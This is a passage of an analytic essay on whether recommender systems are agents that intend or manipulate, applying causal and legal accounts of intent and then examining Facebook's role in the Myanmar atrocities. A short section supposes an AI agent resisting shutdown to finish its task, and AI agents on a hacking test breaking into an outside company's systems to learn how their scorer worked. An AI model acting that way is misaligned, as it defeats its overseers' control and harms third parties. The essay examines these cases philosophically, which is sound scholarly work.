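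In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extended the account to software, arguing that AI systems and organised groups are both non-human agents and raise many of the same questions. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) observes that many existing AI systems seem to qualify immediately as agents on List and Pettit's definition.

### Five things to test

The verdicts below come from applying these accounts to a thermostat, a market, two kinds of recommender, and a platform company together with its models and A/B tests.

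| | Intentional stance | Interactive, autonomous, adaptable | Biological account | Causal test | List and Pettit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | Only with its designers | Barely |
| Market | Sometimes | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
| Myopic ranking model | Yes | While it is learning | No | With its training, for clicks only | Yes |
| Recommender that plans ahead | Yes | While it is learning | No | With its training, for clicks and users' preferences | Yes |
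| Platform company | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat has a reading, a setting and a switch, which is just enough for it to count as an agent for List and Pettit. We can predict what it will do by saying that it wants the room to be at 20°C, but we can also predict it by knowing how the switch works. It isn't adaptable, because its rule never changes. On its own, it also fails the causal test, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

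Economists can sometimes predict prices by treating a competitive market as if it aimed to maximise the total benefit from trade, but this works badly if one seller dominates. Prices respond to news, move without news as traders deal with one another, and respond differently once traders change their habits. A market therefore has at least as good a claim as a river to meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria. It does not meet List and Pettit's conditions because it has no single set of aims on which it acts. Under the causal test, the traders are the agents, but a researcher who recorded prices and sales and left out the traders might mistake the market for an agent.

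A ranking model may learn nothing between rounds of training. During that time it isn't adaptable, and it fails the causal test for the same reason as the thermostat. In reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. While it is learning, either kind of recommender easily qualifies as an agent on most accounts. It predicts which items a user will click on and picks the best, so an outsider can anticipate its choices by assuming that it wants clicks.

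The company is the only one of the five that might meet the biological standard. Its staff hire their own successors, decide what belongs to the company and earn the money that keeps it going. But company law also defines the company's boundaries, which makes them look more like boundaries drawn by observers.

Only the causal test distinguishes between the two recommenders. Under all five accounts, the company that runs each recommender is at least as strong a candidate for agency as the recommender itself.

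### Where the agent ends

Figà-Talamanca uses an octopus to argue that Floridi and Sanders's criteria are too easy to meet. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When the octopus fetches food, the tentacle controls where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. A tentacle meets all three criteria because it responds to what it touches, moves without detailed instructions from the brain and adjusts its movements. Figà-Talamanca argues that it still isn't an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing, and that an AI system likewise has agency only in relation to the people who interact with it or the wider organisation in which it works.

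The causal test supports a similar conclusion more precisely. The myopic model in the two-round example would show a moderate item first whether seeing an extreme one would make users much keener on such items later or put them off for good. So it is a minimal agent with respect to clicks, but not with respect to what users want. The planner would adapt to these effects, since it starts with an extreme item only if that raises the chance of a later click on another extreme item above 0.6.

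A company can adapt to its effects on users even if every model it tests is myopic. In the earlier A/B test, the model that wrongly showed an extreme item first won by about 120,000 clicks to 100,000. If extreme items had no effect on users, it would have got only about 90,000, and the engineers would have kept its rival, even though each model would still have chosen the same first item. The process of testing and selecting models therefore responds to how recommendations change people, even if nobody at the company knows that they do.

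This is the strongest case for an agent that changes people's preferences without a human plan. But the agent is the larger system, which includes the engineers who choose the metric, run the tests and approve the winning version. People who say "the algorithm did it" usually mean to exclude those engineers.

The engineers' contribution can vary. If they approve whichever version gets more clicks, a short script could replace them without changing which models the company chooses. The boundary could then reasonably include only the software, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, where selection was automatic. If the engineers would reject a winning version on learning that it won by making people more hostile, their judgement helps determine the outcome. To find out which description fits, an investigator would have to look at what staff did when they had such information.

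Retraining makes the conclusion about the myopic model less certain. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe. They point out that engineers commonly build these user models from past clicks, which depend on how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the user model would be different, and so would the recommendations. A myopic model that engineers retrain on recent clicks can adapt in the same indirect way. Unlike the planner, it only follows preferences that have already changed.

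The test also depends on how researchers describe the system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system with one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how well each action will turn out. In a detailed description, the two parts are separate agents, and the one that chooses actions only follows the other's predictions. In a coarser description, the whole system is one agent with an incentive to influence its surroundings. Researchers could similarly describe a ranking model and the tests that select it as two things or as one.

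The method groups decisions into agents by the objective they serve, so when a robot helps a person and both have the same objective, it wrongly identifies them as a single agent. If engineers at a platform company earn bonuses for raising engagement and the ranking model also learns to raise it, the method might fail to distinguish a single large agent from a group of people using a tool.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds a more basic criticism. The test requires researchers to separate ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse turns, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which it decides, but it doesn't define what counts as a mechanism. The same causal model can contain an agent if researchers include mechanism variables and none if they leave them out. The paper also objects that people can't apply the method in practice. The method can still make a claim about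 agency more precise, because whoever makes the claim must specify which change in the world the system would adapt to. But no one has run such a test on Facebook.

### Objections to calling software an agent

If a river or a tentacle can pass, calling something an agent conveys very little. One response is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase the agency of an algorithmic system, especially in combination:

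- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

A person reviewing the literature with a search engine still has to choose the search terms, read the papers and write the summary. A system that did all this after being told only the topic would be more agentic than the search engine. Chan and colleagues contrast such a system with factory robots, which they call autonomous but not agents. Many of these robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

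A myopic ranking model scores high on three of the four characteristics of agency. Engineers train it to find posts that will get clicks without specifying which ones, nobody checks each feed before a user sees it, and it has a measurable objective. It does little long-term planning, whereas a recommender trained to bring users back next week does more and so has more agency. A scale like this captures a difference that most yes-or-no accounts miss, but it doesn't settle how much agency a system needs before it counts as the author of a harm.

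Another objection is that the word "agent" leads readers to imagine a mind. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described pursuit, conflict and fear. They add that grammar may encourage the same habit. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" makes the program sound like an intentional speaker. Harari's "decided" does the same for Facebook's ranking. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives and conditions of use come from people, which describes a recommender quite well.

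Some critics go further and call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and the often badly paid work behind these systems. Chan and colleagues agree that the myth hides these things, but they think that people who rule out agency in software from the start will fail to notice when they are handing decisions over to it. They also deny that calling software an agent excuses anybody, since an employer can be liable for harm done by an employee it was negligent in hiring. This is a fair reply to the argument about blame, but it does less to answer the worry about language, because many readers will never see the narrow definition that Chan and colleagues give.

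The philosopher Deborah Johnson has objected that computer systems are artefacts, and that any purposes they have come from the people who design and use them. She and Mario Verdicchio wrote in 2017 that the behaviour of such artefacts is "in the control of the humans that design them". *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) also challenges Floridi and Sanders, using their own method of levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

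Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to oppose the idea that developers have full control. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, the researchers set the goal of getting clicks, but the strategy of polarising users originated in training. The system was doing what its reward favoured, so the strategy was not a bug. Johnson could accept all this and still say that the *purpose* belonged to people.

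Dennett's answer to such arguments is that human purposes also come from somewhere else, namely natural selection. If having a purpose that came from elsewhere ruled out agency, people might not be agents either. However, a recommender trained on clicks cannot decide that something else matters more, the way a person can decide that health matters more than an inherited taste for sugar. Kenton and colleagues also partly support Johnson, since they say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

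More recently, in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi defended a kind of agency that requires no intelligence. He argued that language models such as ChatGPT can act successfully without understanding anything. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano remarks that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the simpler example of a robot that can carry out complex tasks in a room without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

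van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disagrees with Floridi on both points, denying that language models are free of intelligence and doubting that they are agents. On van Lier's narrower account, an agent is something that things can be "up to". Harari's claim that the algorithms "decided" to spread hatred seems to need an agent of that kind, and it is hard to see what would be up to a formula that sorts posts by predicted engagement. Floridi's thinner notion supports a more modest claim, that Facebook's system selected Wirathu's posts because they were likely to get a response.

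## Whether an algorithm can intend or manipulate

An agent can do harm without meaning to, as a dog does when it knocks over a child while chasing a ball. People who accuse recommenders of radicalising or manipulating users often mean something stronger, that the system was *trying* to change them. If they are right, the fourth premise would hold in a fuller sense than the thin accounts of agency can establish.

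Several researchers have defined intention in ways that someone could check in software without first deciding whether software has a mind. They broadly agree about aims and means but disagree about side effects, which would include much of the damage that people blame on recommenders.

### Intention in criminal law

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) starts from criminal law, mostly English. He thinks definitions built on psychology or ethics would give programmers less protection in court. One of his main examples is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance.

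| Kind of intent | What it requires | In the bomb case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The agent aims at the result. | Collecting the insurance money |
| Means-end | The result is a necessary step towards that aim. | Destroying the plane |
| Oblique | The agent does not aim at the result but is almost certain that it will come with the aim. | Killing the passengers |
| Ulterior | The agent has committed itself to acting with such an intention later, if a certain situation arises. | Resolving on Monday to plant the bomb on Friday if the flight is full |

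People intend the means they choose as much as the ends they pursue. In 1960 an English court held that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

For direct intent, Ashton requires that the agent could have acted differently, can observe or infer whether the result occurs, believes its action can cause the result, and aims at that result. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill. Oblique intent requires the agent to be nearly certain of the result, but only on the assumption that its plan works. Someone who tries to destroy a plane with a bomb that has a one-in-ten chance of exploding expects the passengers to live, but he obliquely intends their deaths because he knows they will die if the plane blows up.

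These definitions are hard for a ranking formula to meet because they depend on what the agent itself believes. In the earlier example, a formula promoted a false rumour that led to 500 threats. A formula that predicts only clicks doesn't obliquely intend the threats, however regularly they follow, because it makes no prediction about them. An engineer who had seen the figures and left the formula running might well intend them obliquely. Engineers also choose what a system predicts, so they can design one that makes no predictions about harm.

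A system that plans ahead is a less clear case. Ashton notes that some reinforcement learners are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions lead to reward without explicitly predicting their effects. He thinks they still plan implicitly. The Q-learning recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained is of this type. It learned that showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user led to more clicks later, but it did not have to represent that the user was becoming more left-wing.

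One clause in Ashton's definition would settle such cases too easily because, applied literally, it would turn almost every foreseen side effect into an aim. If an agent's aim is unclear, the clause allows a court to infer that the agent aimed at a result it foresaw and could have made less likely by acting differently. Ashton defends this by saying that courts already do it when somebody fires a loaded gun at a person's head. But a patient who goes to have a tooth out foresees the pain and could have avoided it by staying at home. By this clause, the patient aims at the pain, although Ashton elsewhere counts it as a side effect that the patient intends only obliquely.

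### The counterfactual test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) take another approach in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work, values each possible result, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Roughly, such an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

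The planning recommender in the two-round example shows an extreme item in both rounds, for an expected total of 1.2 clicks. If extreme items no longer shifted the user, opening with one would bring at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 expected clicks, while two moderate items would bring 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the planner would open with a moderate item. It therefore opens with the extreme item because doing so shifts the user, and in this formal sense it intends the shift as a means to later clicks.

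Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, guarantee the effect instead of taking it away. If Alice waters her plants to make them grow, she will stop bothering once she knows they will grow anyway. An agent intends an outcome if, for some alternative action:

expected score of the actual choice ≤ expected score of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

If the user were going to shift regardless of what the system showed, the planner could show a moderate item first and an extreme one second, for 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 clicks. That is more than 1.2, so the planner intends the shift under this version too.

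The myopic system fails the test for intending the shift. It normally opens with a moderate item, which shifts nobody. Model B, from the A/B example, opened with an extreme item only because it overestimated the chance of an immediate click. Guaranteeing the shift would not change that estimate, so the model would make the same choice. It intends the click, because if a click were certain whatever it showed, it would have no reason to prefer the extreme item.

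The A/B test that selected model B would have selected model A if users in both groups were going to shift anyway. Model A would show a moderate item and then an extreme one, getting about 130,000 clicks to model B's 120,000, so the engineers would keep A. The selection process therefore changes its choice when the shift is guaranteed, although neither model does, and nobody at the company needs to know that users are changing.

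The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill both his cousin Rufus and a woman called Sibella. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die anyway, and vice versa, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Both papers deal with this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act. The agent intends every outcome in that set, which for Louis means both deaths. A recommender that showed inflammatory posts partly for immediate clicks and partly for their effect on the user would need the same treatment.

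Whether a result was intended can also depend on the alternative considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if it was another job at the same pay. An auditor must similarly choose whether to compare a recommender's output with another ranked feed or with a chronological one.

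### Side effects and descriptions

The counterfactual accounts differ from the law on side effects. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so by their test he did not intend to destroy the car. Ashton points out that, on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the plane bomber likewise does not intend the passengers' deaths.

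A recommender could predict with near-certainty that its recommendations would lead to ethnic violence, yet have an objective that does not penalise violence. It would intend the violence under Ashton's definition of oblique intent but not under the counterfactual test. The counterfactual test is better at identifying what guides a system's choices, which is what matters for a claim about agency. Oblique intent matters more for culpability, since few people would excuse a bomber just because he had nothing against the passengers he killed.

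Intention also depends on how the agent represents what it is doing. Ward and colleagues describe a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. The same point weakens Harari's claim that Facebook's algorithms decided to spread hatred. The ranking may have promoted Wirathu's posts in order to get comments and shares, in the formal sense. It doesn't follow that it intended to promote *hateful* posts, unless the model had learned to recognise hatred and used that to predict responses, and outsiders don't know whether it had.

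### Judging intention from behaviour

Researchers can seldom read a system's beliefs from its code, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that relies only on behaviour. The researcher guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system then acts differently. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player runs right to collect a coin at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change its route.

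Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

That inference is a little hasty. They treat a change in the meaning of GPT-4's answer as a change in its policy, but their definition concerns the policy itself, the rule that connects situations to actions. A thermostat leaves the heater off if the room will be warm anyway, but it is still following the same rule. If a different output were enough to show intention, thermostats would have intentions about room temperature.

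Another trial shows how hard it is to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised it from the start, and the extra sentence led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

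Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the belief-based one if the system always makes the best possible choice, however the world changes, and departs from its usual choice only when it gains by doing so. A/B testing falls well short of these conditions, because it only picks the better of the versions engineers have built. It does respond when users shift, but this is poor evidence that it has anything like a belief about them. The test is also hard to run on a recommender with real users, because no experimenter can guarantee that a real person will become more extreme. It is much easier to run with simulated users.

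### Consciousness and blame

The two-round planner passes the test for intention, though it only needs to compare four totals and pick the largest, and nobody would suppose it is aware of anything. Ward and colleagues distinguish their sense of intention from intentional mental states. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define a system's intent as something like planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for making it safe.

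Blame needs separate treatment even in the formal theories. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how blameworthy an action is, compared with an alternative, without mentioning intention:

degree of blameworthiness = increase in the probability of the bad outcome × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

The larger N is, the less the clicks lost by choosing the alternative count as an excuse. In the two-round example, opening with an extreme item raises from 0 to 1 the probability that the user is shifted, and opening with a moderate item instead would lose 0.2 clicks. If N is one click, the degree is 1 × (1 − 0.2) ÷ 1 = 0.8. The degree is the same for the planner, which intends the shift, and for model B, which causes it by mistake.

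That assumes we use the real probabilities. If we used model B's own estimates, on which it changes nobody, its degree would be zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent's own estimates are sometimes the wrong ones to use. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not know about a drug's side effect because he never read the leaflet. We should judge such people by what they should have believed. But a ranking model hasn't neglected to read anything, as the doctor did. If somebody should have known that the model would change its users, it was the people who built and tested it. The formula can compare two actions, but it can't show that whatever performed them is capable of deserving blame.

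### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Many critics would accept that a recommender intends nothing in the ordinary sense and still call it manipulative. The word also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation without intention is possible.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025, *Moral Philosophy and Politics*) describes a typical case on an invented platform called Sharely. One evening Alice scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and begins to feel dissatisfied with her evenings at home. An advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. Sharely's algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs, especially in the evening.

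Carroll, Chan and colleagues quote the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), who define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Graff traces the emphasis on intention to older accounts of manipulation between people. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards the manipulator accepts, for instance by making the person believe something the manipulator knows is false. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, a wrong attitude to steering other people, and allows that the manipulator's intention may be subconscious.

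Graff's variation on the story gives a good reason to require some such attitude. Alice is in the same anxious mood when her friend Brandon happens to message her about the concert. She may decide just as badly, but Brandon has not manipulated her, because he did not know she was anxious.

If manipulation requires an intention, someone or something at Sharely must have had it. Graff considers the company, its employees and its algorithm, and finds problems with each. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, and corporate statements are too carefully managed to reveal much about them. Individual employees may each be unable to foresee an effect that the company as a whole could have foreseen. The idea that an algorithm has intentions is so controversial that it would be unwise to base opposition to harmful online influence on it.

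The formal definitions clarify that last option, but it still fails. As Graff reads them, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require the manipulator to intend the influence to be *hidden*. Suppose the two-round planner would gain just as many clicks from users who knew exactly what it was doing. If the influence were guaranteed to stay hidden, the planner would have no reason to change its choice. It intends to shift users but not to hide that it is doing so, so by their definition it doesn't manipulate anyone. A system would come closer to manipulation if users left when they noticed its influence and it learned to avoid being noticed.

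### Manipulation without a manipulator's mind

Jessica Pepp and colleagues (2022) define manipulation by the influence and its explanation, without reference to the manipulator's state of mind. In the passage Graff quotes, something counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. Brandon's message doesn't meet this condition, since he would have sent it whatever Alice's mood. Sharely's timeline does, because it looks as it does partly because such timelines get people like Alice to click.

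*Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post by Pepp and her co-authors, describes a case that any account of manipulation has to exclude. Someone gives a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses his reason entirely, but the person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp's requirement excludes the case as long as the effect on Daniel doesn't help explain what the person did.

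On this account, model B's behaviour can count as manipulation even though neither the model nor any engineer intended to change anyone. When the model first shows an extreme item by mistake, the effect on the user does not help explain why the model chose it. But after the A/B test, the company uses model B because users who saw the extreme item clicked more afterwards. The shift in those users then helps explain why millions of people see extreme items.

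Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a self-learning algorithm produced a particular output. The objection is weaker for a system that a company chose by experiment, because it is possible to find out whether the company kept a version for its effect on users without explaining every feed. The company could compare how the versions performed in the first days of the test and in later weeks, and check whether the winner's advantage came from changes in the users.

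The philosopher Michael Klenk also separates manipulation from intention. In Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, he argues that influence can be non-accidental because it has a function, even if no one intends it. On his "indifference view", a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons to do what the manipulator wants. Clicks illustrate this indifference, because a click on a false rumour counts the same as one on an accurate report.

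Klenk also argues, in *(Online) manipulation*, that manipulation is sometimes overt and is better understood as careless influence. For example, someone whose mother sighs that she will just spend Christmas alone can usually recognise the manipulation, and may go home anyway.

The indifference view seems to classify too much as manipulation. An engagement formula is just as indifferent when it recommends a recipe that the user is delighted to find. Either that recommendation is manipulative too, and calling something manipulative no longer implies that it is very bad, or something other than indifference must distinguish it from the recommendations that people object to.

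Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use, without combining them into a definition of their own:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in some way would raise the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system reliably acts on that incentive, as if it were planning to.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
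- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Each of these is hard to measure. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and not act on it, and an untrained system that behaves at random could, very rarely, act manipulatively without any incentive. Asking people whether an algorithm has influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm by how far someone has moved from their original preferences would count a news reader who has learned something as harmed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues therefore look to methods that compare how people changed with how they would have changed anyway, as the earlier simulations of preference shifts did with "natural" preferences.

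In Alice's case, the incentive is clear and the influence is at least partly covert. Intent depends on whether Sharely's algorithm planned the sequence of photographs or merely found that the advertisement did well with people in a similar mood. Harm is the hardest to establish, because Alice and Brandon may enjoy their evening.

### Autonomy instead of manipulation

Graff argues that manipulation, as philosophers usually understand it, is the wrong concept for such cases, though he leaves open whether a broader concept might cover them. He thinks the risk to Alice's autonomy is what matters, and proposes that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it.

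Autonomy, in his sense, involves being able to act for good reasons, and requires that those reasons fit a person's wider commitments and plans. Going out because one has just seen thirty photographs of parties may meet neither condition, even if the evening goes well. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues offers some evidence about the fit, because for political tweets, what people engaged with in the moment differed from what they wanted on reflection.

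Graff's view has the advantage that we can apply it without finding an intention. It also handles Brandon's case correctly, since he could not have predicted that his message would put Alice's judgement at risk. But Graff admits that he has no clear-cut criteria for distinguishing wrongful from harmless influence, and much ordinary advertising might fail his two conditions. His view also describes a wrong to individual users, so showing societal harm requires a separate argument.

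The shift from manipulation to autonomy is awkward for the claim that the algorithm was the agent of the harm. Graff describes the wrong as a kind of negligence, in which the company knew, or should have known, what its algorithm might do to users and failed to prevent it. On that account, the software could be as mindless as an icy road, and the company would be the agent at fault for leaving it untreated.

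### Agents with aims nobody gave them

AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves are a harder case than recommenders because they have more room to form their own aims while pursuing the one they were built for. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot designed to fetch coffee that resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has done so. Nobody gave it the aim of staying on. But if it were certain to stay on anyway, it would have no reason to resist, so by the counterfactual test it intends to stay on as a means to fetching the coffee. Groups of agents would be harder to judge. Suppose that hundreds of agents taking a test of their hacking abilities broke into an outside company's computers, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. That aim could have grown out of the one they were given, since knowing how a scorer works helps an agent score well. The counterfactual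 test predicts that agents who already understood the scorer would have much less reason to break in. But the counterfactual test applies to one agent at a time, and the main motive for the attack may not have been the motive of every agent that joined it.

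## How much human intention lay behind three cases

The claim that no human planned a harm can mean that nobody anywhere intended it, that nobody at the company behind the system intended it, or that nobody at the company foresaw it. One of these can be true while another is false, so testing the fifth premise means asking who chose the objective, who foresaw the harm, who heard about it and what they did.

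In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify societal-scale risks by whether one group is accountable for a technology and by what that group expected or wanted.

| Type | The people who created the technology |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is primarily accountable for it. |
| 2. Bigger than expected | They expected no major effect on society. |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major effect, but no substantial risk of harm. |
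| 4. Wilful indifference | They expected harm and allowed it as a side effect of a goal such as profit. |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | They intended harm and were not acting for a state. |
| 6. State weaponisation | They intended harm and were acting for a state. |

The paper's example of the first type is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes.

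The types match the grades of fault only roughly. Types 5 and 6 require purpose, and type 4 covers both knowledge and recklessness. Types 2 and 3 don't separate negligence from blameless ignorance, because they depend on what the creators expected rather than what they should have expected. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that TASRA also leaves out whether humans took part in causing a catastrophe, and how many. In Myanmar, a great many people who had not created Facebook took part in causing the harm.

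### Myanmar, 2012–2018

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Soldiers killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) called for the prosecution of senior officers, including for genocide. It also called the role of social media "significant" and, in a passage that Euronews (2018) quotes, described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate".

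There is good evidence that people deliberately used Facebook against the Rohingya. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites a New York Times investigation from October 2018, which found that hundreds of Myanmar military personnel had run a campaign against them on the platform for about five years. They set up fake accounts, news pages and celebrity pages, and posted inflammatory content on them at peak viewing times.

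UN investigators who prepare evidence for prosecutions later reached a similar conclusion. For the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), they studied material from July to December 2017 on 43 Facebook pages. According to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), they found that the army had secretly created a network of pages and used it to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya in a "systematic and coordinated" way.

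Ma Ba Tha, the Buddhist nationalist movement to which Wirathu belonged, also ran an operation. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked with civil society groups in Myanmar, found that the movement and the army together employed hundreds of full-time staff. They wrote clickbait headlines, asked readers to like and share, and tagged many accounts in one post, apparently to get their posts into more people's feeds. Both groups also bought advertising on Facebook.

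To an ordinary user, the result could look like a whole country spontaneously turning against a minority. Nozick would have called the actual explanation a hidden-hand one, since much of what looked like public opinion was designed.

Some of it did come from people with no such plan. In 2016 Facebook introduced its Instant Articles programme in Myanmar, paying publishers according to how many people viewed and clicked on their articles. A successful publisher could earn thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average salary. In 2015, six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook were legitimate news outlets. By 2017 only two were, and in 2018 none were. Rio told Amnesty that many of the clickbait sites repeated anti-Rohingya stories, such as claims that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques, and that some of their owners were simply running a business.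 Like the advertiser who picks a revolting picture for its clicks, those owners spread fear to earn money, and the violence was not part of their plan.

### What the ranking added in Myanmar

Harari's claim that Facebook's algorithms "decided" to spread hatred leaves out the hundreds of people who wrote posts to suit those algorithms. The claim could still be partly right. If a propagandist's post would have reached a few thousand followers in a chronological feed but reached a million people in a ranked one, the ranking caused much of the harm.

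The UN mission's findings can't settle this. One of its members, the lawyer Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. Time reported that its chair had said earlier in 2018 that social media played a "determining role", but he was talking about the whole platform. The mission recommended an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

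Amnesty argues that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya. Its evidence from before the violence consists mostly of people's observations. After riots in Mandalay in 2014, for instance, Facebook offered users stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" to post under hateful content. Matt Schissler, an academic working in Myanmar, said the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that someone was enjoying a post, and so showed the post to more people. His explanation fits how engagement ranking works, but nobody has published figures showing how many more people saw these posts. An aid worker who received death threats on Facebook in 2017 recalled that the most hateful comments appeared first and that he never saw calls for peace. His account is believable, but he couldn't compare his feed with a chronological one.

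The most specific figure comes from the Facebook Papers, the internal documents that Frances Haugen gave to the US Congress in 2021. In 2020, staff investigated a video by Wirathu, whom Facebook had supposedly banned two years earlier. More than 70% of its views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. According to the same document, chaining accounted for 53% of the time that people in Myanmar spent on Facebook video. Views and time are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that chaining contributed only somewhat more to Wirathu's video than to videos in general. The figure is also from three years after the massacres.

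Amnesty also cites a study of the Rwandan genocide, in which killings were 65–77% higher in villages that could receive a radio station's propaganda. This supports the claim that mass propaganda can lead to violence. It also suggests how much violence propaganda can cause without ranking, because a radio station sends the same broadcast to every listener.

The ranking probably helped the campaigns, but nobody knows by how much. The case that Facebook itself made a difference is stronger. Wirathu told BuzzFeed in 2016 that without the internet few people would have known his opinions. By the end of 2017, two official pages of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had 1.3 million and 2.7 million followers, who could have seen his posts whether or not Facebook ranked their feeds.

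### What Facebook knew about Myanmar

Amnesty lists warnings to the company from every year between 2012 and 2017. These are some of them, with the company's main responses.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| November 2012 | Htaike Htaike Aung, of a digital-development group in Myanmar, raises hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy. |
| November 2013 | The journalist Aela Callan raises it with a vice-president at the company's headquarters. |
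| July 2014 | A false rape accusation spreads on Facebook in Mandalay. Two people die in four days of riots, and the authorities block the site. Facebook later supports the stickers and translates its rules into Burmese. |
| March 2015 | Schissler tells staff at headquarters that hate speech on Facebook is getting people killed. One of them asks whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide, and he answers that it could. |
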